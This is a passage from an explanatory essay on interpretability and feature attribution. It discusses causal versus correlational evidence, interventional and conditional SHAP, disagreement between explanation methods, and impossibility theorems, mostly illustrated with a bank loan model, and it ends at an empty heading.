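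Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Researchers might first find that a classifier can predict refusals from the activations in one layer. To see why this isn't enough to show that the layer causes refusals, suppose that half of all prompts mention weapons and that an activation *h* is high for exactly those prompts. An earlier part of the network makes the model refuse 90% of them and 10% of the rest, while *h* itself has no effect. Then

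$$
P(\text{refuse} \mid h \text{ high}) = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid do(h \text{ high})) = 0.5
$$

The expression on the left covers only the prompts for which *h* happens to be high. The *do* on the right means researchers set *h* to a high value for every prompt. Since *h* does nothing, the model still refuses half of them.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
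|---|---|---|
| **Association:** a classifier predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| **Intervention:** replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
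| **Counterfactual:** for one harmful prompt that the model obeyed, a particular change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked for this prompt | The change will work for other prompts |

An intervention that works can still leave the mechanism uncertain, because another route may produce the same result. For example, the lender rejects people for either low income or high debt. Switching a component on can show that it is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it.

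Another weakness of steering is that a researcher may control a behaviour without having found the variable that normally produces it. For example, adding 20 points to every total just before the bank compares it with the pass mark would increase approvals, even though nothing in the loan formula represents leniency.

Averages can also hide individual cases. If an intervention raises the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 10% to 80%, the model still obeys a fifth of them, and the average does not show which ones. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a researcher can run the same prompt again with a changed activation and see what that exact change would have done. It is much harder to find out what would have happened if the model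 had classified the request as harmful and everything else had stayed the same. Researchers may not know which activations to change, and they have to decide whether later parts of the network may respond to the change or must keep their original values.

By these standards, the contexts that activate a neuron are evidence of association. They can support a prediction about when the neuron will be active, but not a claim about what the model uses it for. Descriptions based on these contexts can score well even on networks with random structure. The ablations by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap support stronger claims, at least for the texts they used.

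Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That count depends on reading common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, so some of those claims may only be loosely worded.

### Findings that someone can use

A developer who only wants a chatbot to refuse more often may not need to identify a unique mechanism, because a reliable way of steering it may be enough. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) would judge interpretability research partly by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. They ask how concrete the proposed action is and how well the researchers have tested it.

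Suppose someone finds the debt neuron in the bank's tiny network. If they propose reducing its weight from 10 to 5, the bank can test the change on past loans by checking whether it would have approved more people who repaid and how many more defaults it would have caused. The bank can't do much with a claim that the finding "could support fairer lending".

Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Shone and Dunlap (2026) make such comparisons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons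 worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. This could change whether a developer decides a model is safe to release.

Judging research by its uses has drawbacks. Orgad and colleagues quote David Bau, who argues for curiosity-driven work because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. They agree that such work has value and say that not every project has to lead to action immediately. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task shows little about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would fail there. A developer who relies on a steering method without knowing why it works can't easily predict when it will stop working.

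Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards more specific questions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now focuses more on present safety problems, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency, so the change is not evidence that a full understanding would be useless.

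A finding also has to make sense to the person who needs it. In *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person receiving it and communicated well. In Ayonrinde's view, mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness. Orgad and colleagues similarly treat understandability as separate from faithfulness. A developer may find it useful to know that "layers 7 and 9 interact", though that probably isn't enough to fix a bug, while a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs.

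The usual remedy is to simplify the explanation, but Ayonrinde proposes teaching people new concepts before or during it. An applicant who doesn't understand "debt-to-income ratio above 0.4" could learn what the ratio is instead of getting a vaguer reason. Orgad and colleagues cite research in which chess grandmasters learned new concepts that researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, so teaching can work for experts with time to study. A bank could hardly expect the same effort from every applicant. If teaching does work, though, a person may come to understand an explanation that they couldn't before, even though the model hasn't changed.

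### The regulator and the income records

The loan formula is a good test of how much the regulator could learn from a complete account of the mechanism, because every part of it is known. Suppose the bank records only the salary from an applicant's main job, and more women than men have a second job. One woman earns $50,000 from two jobs, but the bank records $40,000. With a debt of 2, she scores 40 + 24 − 8 = 56 and the bank rejects her. If the bank had recorded her full income, she would have scored 62 and received the loan.

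At another bank with the same formula and accurate records, an applicant earns $40,000 and also has a debt of 2. Both calculations are identical at every step. If both banks instead used identical neural networks, every weight and activation for these two applicants would match, so nobody could tell from a complete account of the circuits which bank's records were wrong. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. The regulator would need to compare the bank's records with something outside the model, such as payslips or tax returns.

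Biased data may leave traces in a model, but those traces may not be enough to show that the data are biased. Suppose the bank trained a network on past loans and included sex among the inputs. If the records understated women's incomes, women would tend to repay more often than men with the same recorded income, and the network might learn to add points for women. A researcher who found this circuit would have good reason to check women's recorded incomes. But the network could learn the same circuit from accurate records if women repaid more often for some other reason, so the regulator would still need the payslips to determine whether the records understated women's incomes.

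| Question | Can the mechanism settle it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use sex to calculate the score? | Yes | Nothing |
| Would this applicant have passed with a debt of 1? | Yes | Nothing |
| Do women score lower than men on average? | Only in part | The applicants' sex and recorded figures |
| Do the records understate women's incomes? | No | Payslips or tax returns |
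| Do people who score 60 usually repay? | No | Repayment records |

People can often answer even the questions about the model without understanding its mechanism. The bank can find out whether an applicant would have passed with a debt of 1 just by entering the new figure and running the model again. Knowing the mechanism helps most when nobody knows which inputs to try, for example when a hidden rule applies only to a rare combination of circumstances.

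The regulator will still need the model after checking the payslips. If the bank understated someone's income by $10,000, the formula put their score 6 points too low, so anyone with this error who scored at least 54 but less than 60 lost a loan because of it. With a neural network, the bank could find these people by running their corrected incomes through the model. If the bank had also trained the network on the wrong incomes, it would have to correct those records and retrain it, since the errors might have affected everyone's scores.

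## Whether a prediction has one correct attribution

A prediction can have more than one correct attribution. Even a model that only repeats one of its inputs has two different sets of Shapley values, and both are correct. Researchers who score attribution methods against a "ground truth" assume that each prediction has only one correct attribution, just as running the model again with a corrected income gives an applicant exactly one new score.

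### Two Shapley values for one model

Suppose a bank stores every applicant's income twice, from the application form (*x*₁) and from a payslip (*x*₂), and the two figures always agree. The bank rescales both to average 0, and for one applicant both are 1. The model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. Its output for this applicant is 1 and its average output is 0, so the attributions have to add up to 1.

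The Shapley formula needs a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of known features. In the loan example, the unknown features took their values from one reference person. SHAP more often averages the model's output over many people, and it can do this in two ways:

$$
v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]
$$

Interventional SHAP, which some papers call marginal, sets the known features to the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, as if they were independent of the known ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the known features.

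| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. Interventional SHAP sets the payslip figure to 1 but still draws the form figure from everybody, so the average output stays at 0. Conditional SHAP uses only people whose payslip figure is 1. Their form figure is also 1, so the average output is 1.

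With two features there are two possible orders, and each gets a weight of one half:

$$
\phi_1 = \tfrac12[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]
$$

$$
\phi_2 = \tfrac12[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})]
$$

- Interventional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0
- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

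The first pair answers the question of whether the model uses *x*₂. The model doesn't, because changing the payslip figure would leave the output at 1. The second pair answers the question of whether *x*₂ carries information about the output, which it does, because someone who saw only the payslip could predict the output perfectly. If a researcher took either pair as the ground truth, the other would be wrong by half a unit on each feature.

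This also happens when the features are correlated but not identical. If they are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of ρ, conditional SHAP gives 1 − ρ/2 to *x*₁ and ρ/2 to *x*₂, so the unused feature gets 0.4 when ρ is 0.8. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

### Choosing a version by its purpose

People who object to conditional SHAP think a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses nearly the same example, with inputs that are 0 or 1, to argue that conditional values can mislead. Others object to interventional SHAP because it runs the model on people who couldn't exist, such as someone with an average income on the form and a high one on the payslip. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features. Some of the combinations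 that the method needs lie far outside the training data, where a complicated model's output may be little better than a guess.

Experts disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for managing risk. The original SHAP paper is ambiguous because it defines the values conditionally but approximates them interventionally.

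Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values should depend on the application. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, then ranked each applicant's features by each type of Shapley value. Starting from the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is not very surprising, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score (here the log odds of default) changes when that feature moves to its average.

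Their second test used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP, because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who doesn't particularly care which ones the model kept. But interventional SHAP also did better when the researchers trained a different model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, so changing the model was another solution.

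Conditional SHAP can even give credit to a feature that was never an input. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement in a survey of 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit because it is correlated with the other features. An analyst could look for proxies for sex by adding it to the explanation of a model that excludes it, though the researchers point out that ordinary correlations can also reveal proxies. Credit for sex would not show that the model takes it as an input.

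*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two versions by splitting the values into parts, but a reader still has to know which part answers their question. Sarpong and Commey also cite a catalogue by Sundararajan and Najmi that lists four different "Shapley values" for explaining models, so the name alone does not identify the calculation.

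### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant differences in the top features, their order or their signs, since 24 of the 25 thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods.

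The researchers turned these answers into six metrics. The last column of the table applies them to the rejected loan applicant from earlier. For this applicant, LIME gives 6 for income and −4 for debt, and SHAP gives −6 for income and −8 for debt. Features are ranked by size, ignoring the sign.

| Metric | What it measures | LIME against SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods name | 1 |
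| Rank agreement | Share that both put in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both give the same sign | ½ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both put in the same order | 0 |

Four of the six metrics have their lowest possible value, although neither explanation is wrong. LIME gives the effect of adding one unit to a feature, and SHAP gives each feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. One interviewee described an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial, and called this "a clear disagreement". The disagreement might have come from an error, but it can also occur when the two methods measure different things.

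Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which rely on how quickly the output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Sampling error in SHAP can't explain this, because the network had only seven inputs and the researchers could use all 128 subsets of them. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

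To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers surveyed another 25 people, about half of them from universities. Each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and the least popular method only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition will tend to reject an explanation that reveals a surprising fault in the model.

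The paper's best-known result is that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules or no solution. This figure comes from a question at the end about participants' own work, and it covers only the 14 people who had met disagreements in that work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used a metric such as fidelity to the model. The 86% is therefore 12 people, which is enough to show that the problem was real but not to estimate how common it was.

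A metric may not settle which attribution is correct either, because Shanklin and colleagues proved in 2026 that standard tests of faithfulness can conflict. Other recent work examines a different kind of disagreement, in which one method produces different attributions for equally good models.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest Shapley value

Some critics think Shapley values are wrong even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four yes-or-no inputs. In lending terms, suppose a bank sends an application for manual review only if the applicant is a new customer and exactly one of three warning flags is on. All 16 combinations of these inputs are equally common. A new customer with no flags applies, and the model outputs 0, meaning no review.

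The three absent flags guarantee this output, whether or not the customer is new. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The only such set here is the three flags, so being a new customer is irrelevant. Contrastive explanations lead to the same conclusion, because turning on any one flag would trigger a review, while changing "new" to "existing" never would.

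The Shapley calculation asks how much the average output changes when newness becomes known:

| What is already known | Average before | Average after | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| One or two flags are off | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three flags are off | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The result is ¼ × 3/16 + ½ × ¼ + 0, or about 0.172. Each absent flag gets about −0.120. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest Shapley value, ignoring signs.

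Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less common among individual predictions, since each function has 16 possible inputs. Their totals imply that it affected about 10% of all predictions, and that an irrelevant feature came first in only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to functions with more features.

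One possible reply is that the signs differ. Newness has a positive value because it makes a review more likely, so nobody should read it as a reason for the lack of a review. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that newness plays no part in producing this output or in changing it. They also found that in about 12% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

Another reply is that all these numbers are correct but don't show an error. A Shapley value measures how much a feature shifts the expected output, averaged over many possible sets of already known features. Someone who knew nothing about the flags would learn something useful from hearing that the customer was new. Relevance instead concerns which features guarantee the output, and the flags already guarantee it without newness. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper's claim that a feature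 with no influence gets a contribution of zero. But the usual axiom covers only features that don't affect anyone's output, and newness does affect the output for applicants with one flag.

The critics have defended their definition of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows that no irrelevant feature becomes relevant when the definition uses the smallest sets instead of the minimal ones. It also reports misleading rankings for publicly available classifiers, and challenges supporters to identify kinds of classifier for which Shapley values never mislead. But relevance only sorts features into two groups, so it can't rank the three flags or measure how much each matters. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proposes an alternative measure, though its authors were later unsure how it related to Shapley values.

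The example is a good argument against using Shapley values to list what a decision depended on. It gives weaker support to the critics' conclusion that the values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, because that conclusion assumes every explanation should answer the question about guarantees.

### Why one ranking can't fit every good model

The bank with two income records could just as well have trained a model that outputs *x*₂, and its predictions for every real applicant would be the same. Interventional SHAP gives *x*₁ a value of 1 and *x*₂ a value of 0 for the first model, and the reverse for the second, so the most important feature depends on which model the bank happened to train.

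Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They ask for a ranking of features with three properties:

- It is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model under consideration.
- It is **complete** if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Shapley values, which concerns their sum.)

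The proof assumes that for some pair of features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, one model gives *x*₁ the larger attribution and another gives *x*₂ the larger. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say *x*₁. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts *x*₁ first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model's attributions, which put *x*₂ first.

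Under a strict reading of these definitions, completeness is unnecessary. A ranking faithful to both models would have to place *x*₁ above *x*₂ and *x*₂ above *x*₁, which is impossible. Completeness matters if "faithful" means only that the ranking never reverses a model's order, because without completeness a ranking could leave the pair undecided. The paper relies on this weaker meaning when it recommends ties, since a tie is unfaithful to both models in the strict sense.

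Caraker and colleagues use correlation to argue that the proof's assumption is realistic, though correlation appears in neither version of the proof. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles inside a model gives another model that has the same average error but ranks the two features in the opposite order. They add that a random and symmetric training procedure will produce both orders, but admit that one step of that argument is informal.

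Conditional SHAP only partly avoids the impossibility. When two features are identical, it gives each one half in both models, so the models do not rank them differently. At a correlation of 0.9, however, it gives them 0.55 and 0.45 in the first model and the reverse in the second. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility also applies to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric causal positions. They tested this with a standard software package, but note that its interventional mode does not calculate the conditional values exactly.

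The researchers checked their work in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The Lean version has 305 theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms, but the central theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only that both orders occur. AI agents wrote most of the Lean version in one session, but Lean checks proofs the same way whoever writes them. Preparing it also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. The Lean proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but whether a particular bank's models satisfy that assumption has to be tested by experiment.

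### How often retraining changes the ranking

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value, then compared the order of features in pairs with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

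The survey counts a dataset as unstable if even one pair of features is unstable, so datasets with many features are more likely to be counted. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. In a check on eight datasets, it varied between 50% and 75% depending on the settings for the trees. The survey therefore shows that rankings are often unstable somewhere, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the top feature changes.

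High correlation between features also isn't enough to make their importance rankings unstable. In data on breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in only 2%. A set of 32,581 LendingClub loans had three correlated pairs but no instability. Training XGBoost without any random sampling produced identical rankings across 50 different seeds.

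If the difference between two attributions is roughly normally distributed across training runs, the chance that a new model reverses the average order is

$$
P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)
$$

where Δ is the gap between the features' average attributions, σ is the standard deviation of the difference from run to run, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% if the features are equally important on average, 16% if the gap is one standard deviation, and about 2% if it is two.

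This could matter to rejected applicants. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, the model used five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 people it rejected, at least one of 25 retrained models would have given a different main reason.

### Averaging across models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which is to train perhaps 25 models and average their attributions. The bank keeps its original model to make decisions and uses the others only for the explanation. About half of the models would attribute more to one of the two income records and half to the other, so the averaged attributions would be nearly equal.

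An exact tie requires each feature to dominate in the same number of models, which random training rarely produces, so in practice someone has to test whether the gap is statistically significant and declare a tie if it isn't. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals within groups of correlated features to below 1%. But the two tumour measurements still swapped places 30% of the time with 25 models, and the paper's formula suggests that about 120 would be needed to reduce this to 5%. The paper reports no swaps with 50 models, but only 50 were trained, so this probably compares the same average with itself.

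The average also doesn't explain why a particular model rejected an applicant, which is what the applicant usually wants to know. Suppose the bank's model outputs the income on the form, and the bank tells the applicant that the form and the payslip mattered equally. This is a reasonable summary of what models trained on these data tend to use, but it is false of the model that made the decision. Correcting an error in the payslip would not help the applicant. Caraker and colleagues recognise this limit, and recommend that people debugging a deployed model use its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

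### The theorem about fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits that look for proxies. Suppose postcode carries information about race and is correlated with income. An auditor ranks postcode and income by SHAP and flags the model if postcode ranks higher. By the theorem, if the two features are correlated and similarly important, the auditor flags the model with a probability of about one half, and two audits of separately trained models reach opposite conclusions half the time.

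The stated condition is too loose for that figure. It allows the gap in average importance to be as large as about two standard deviations, but the proof relies on a symmetry that makes the gap zero. The paper's formula for reversals gives lower rates as the gap grows:

| Gap in standard deviations | Chance that one audit reverses the average order | Chance that two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
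| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.9 | 3% | 6% |

So an audit can be close to a coin toss, but only when the two features are almost equally important on average.

The two auditors also have to examine different models. If both examine the bank's current model with the same version of SHAP and the same baseline, they will get the same attributions apart from sampling error, which can be small. When Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different random samples of 50 background cases, 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With samples of 200, the figure fell to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, it was 87%.

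The paper describes the verdict on postcode as depending on the random seed instead of on the model's actual reliance, but changing the seed changes the model. If one trained model uses postcode heavily and another uses income, an auditor who reports different rankings for them is right about both. To find out why the bank rejected someone last March, a regulator needs the model the bank used then. Retraining is relevant if the regulator wants to know whether the bank's next model is likely to use postcode too.

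## What people can and cannot infer from attributions

A regulator who has the bank's model, and has settled on a version of SHAP and a baseline, can calculate attributions that nobody will dispute. The rejected applicant, who sees −6 for income, may still want to know whether earning a little more would help. Under the loan formula it would, but the applicant can't infer that from the −6, because another model could give the same applicant the same score and attributions, and lower the score when income rises.

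### Same attributions, opposite effects

In the loan formula, the applicant's income of 4 is worth 24 points and the average income of 5 is worth 30. Suppose a second bank's model treats debt the same way but replaces the straight line for income with a zigzag that reaches 27 points at an income of 3.5, falls to 21 at 4.5 and climbs to 30 at 5. A flexible model might learn such a dip if past borrowers with incomes near 4.5 defaulted more often. A third model follows the original line up to 4.5 and then drops to 18 points at 5.

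| Model | Points at income 4 | Points at income 5 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning $3,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 24 | 30 | −6 | +1.8 |
| Dip | 24 | 30 | −6 | −1.8 |
| Late drop | 24 | 18 | +6 | +1.8 |

The first two models have identical attributions for this applicant, including −8 for debt, but a small raise would help under one and hurt under the other. The first and third respond to a small raise in the same way, yet their attributions have opposite signs. All the attributions are correct, but they compare an income of 4 with an income of 5, and the applicant asked about an income of 4.3.

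An attribution of 0 can also mislead. All three models use income, but its attribution is 0 in each of them for someone with exactly the average income.

### The theorem on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- A method is **complete** if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. (This is the property called efficiency earlier.)
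- A method is **linear** if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Together these fix the attributions for any such sum. If *f<sub>j</sub>* is the function for feature *j*, then

$$
\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]
$$

where the average is over the baseline. For the first two models this is 24 − 30 = −6, whichever complete and linear method the bank uses. Interventional SHAP is one. Another is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case. Conditional SHAP is not linear when features are correlated, since it gave half the credit to a payslip figure that the model ignored.

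Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that a small raise increases the score, and the alternative that it lowers it. The user sees the attributions and follows some rule for rejecting the null hypothesis, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is its chance of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. The theorem states that

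$$
\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}
$$

The first two models show why. Their attributions are the same, so any rule based on them must reject the null hypothesis equally often for both models, say 30% of the time. The rule is then right 70% of the time about the original line and 30% of the time about the dip. Rejecting at random 30% of the time, without looking at the attributions, would do just as well.

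Most of the proof shows that such pairs always exist. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. The construction requires the feature to vary continuously around the case and the baseline to include values further away. The class of possible models must also include ones that combine the chosen behaviour near the case with a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

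By the theorem, attributions alone can't guarantee anything better than guessing when the model could be any member of a rich class. This doesn't mean that SHAP values are random, or that people who rely on them will be wrong about half of all real models. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that lack either property. One such method is to take the model's slope at the applicant's income, which is 6 for the original line and −6 for the dip. The slope answers the question for small enough changes.

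Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models *f*(*x*) = *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x* at *x* = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. This is true if *n* = 2 and the baseline is equally often 0.8 and −0.8. The attribution is then 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1, so the signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. But their stated condition restricts only the average of *x<sup>n</sup>* over the baseline, which isn't enough to guarantee the result. If the baseline is always 0.8, the condition still holds, but the attribution becomes 0.36*a* − 0.2 and the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The choice of baseline can therefore greatly affect how often attributions mislead.

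### Trained networks and direct queries

Attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they checked whether attributions could show that raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether they could show that changing the feature made the output vary more than changing 80% of other features did. They changed each feature by up to 10% of its range.

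SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better, probably because both questions were about small changes. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The first test was a harsh one for SHAP because it used a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help, regardless of whether the person was above or below average. That reading fails even for the loan formula, where it is right about income only for applicants who earn more than average. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can recover the formula's weights by dividing each attribution by the applicant's difference from the baseline, which gives −6 / −1 = 6 for income and −8 / 2 = −4 for debt. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but weaker evidence that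 the values contain nothing useful about trained networks.

The bank can answer the applicant's question without an attribution by running the model again with an income of 4.3. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove that it works for checking whether a model responds to a feature, provided there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Without that limit, a large effect could be confined to a range so narrow that the queries miss it. If the effect shows up in at least 10% of the range, the chance that 22 random queries all miss it is at most 0.9²², or just under 10%. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm.

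Checking many features together takes far more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking ten pixels for a watermark takes about 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90%. A bank can easily run that many, but an applicant needs the bank's permission to run any.

### Advice that can't change smoothly

An applicant may want an attribution to show which changes would improve their outcome, and may also expect applicants with nearly the same details to get nearly the same advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can always meet both expectations.

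An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change the person can make to achieve what they want, whenever such a change exists. A method is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input. For almost any way of measuring what people want, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

One of their examples is an automatic check on profile photographs, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a picture accepted for a Dutch railway card. In a simplified version, let *x* be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. The check accepts the photograph if *x*² is at least 400, so the two brightnesses must differ by at least 20. The user can lighten or darken the background by up to 30.

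- At *x* = −15, the user has to darken the background, because lightening it by 30 only brings *x* to 15.
- At *x* = 15, the user has to lighten it.
- At *x* = 0, either will do.

The attribution must be negative at −15 and positive at 15. If it changes continuously, it is zero somewhere in between, and a zero gives no direction even though every photograph in this range can be fixed. If it jumps instead, two almost identical photographs get attributions that point in opposite directions. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over nearby inputs, gives 2*x* for this function, so it gives no direction at *x* = 0, where the person blends into the background completely.

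This problem arises only where the right direction switches, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem can apply to any case. It never arises for the loan formula, because a straight boundary always has exactly one point closest to the input. An explanation can also avoid it by listing every direction that works, such as "lighten or darken the background". If a method must give a single direction, Fokkema and colleagues would choose useful advice over smoothness.

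### What the recipient already knows about the model

Dividing by the distance from the baseline worked because the reader knew that the loan model was linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) includes such background knowledge in its definition of an informative explanation. The definition starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that agree with the prediction. The explanation then rules out some of these models. It is informative if this also rules out at least one combination of predictions for other cases.

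By this definition, interventional SHAP is completely uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Such trees can have arbitrarily small branches, so for any finite list of other applicants and any predictions chosen for them, some tree makes those predictions and still gives the first applicant the same SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. The same results hold for counterfactual explanations that give any successful change, not necessarily the smallest.

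Attributions count as "informative" if they rule out even a few combinations of predictions, so the negative result is strong and the positive one is fairly weak. If a lender told an applicant that the trees in its model are at most six levels deep, the SHAP values would be informative in this sense, but the applicant might still be unable to infer anything useful from them.

### Conclusions that people draw anyway

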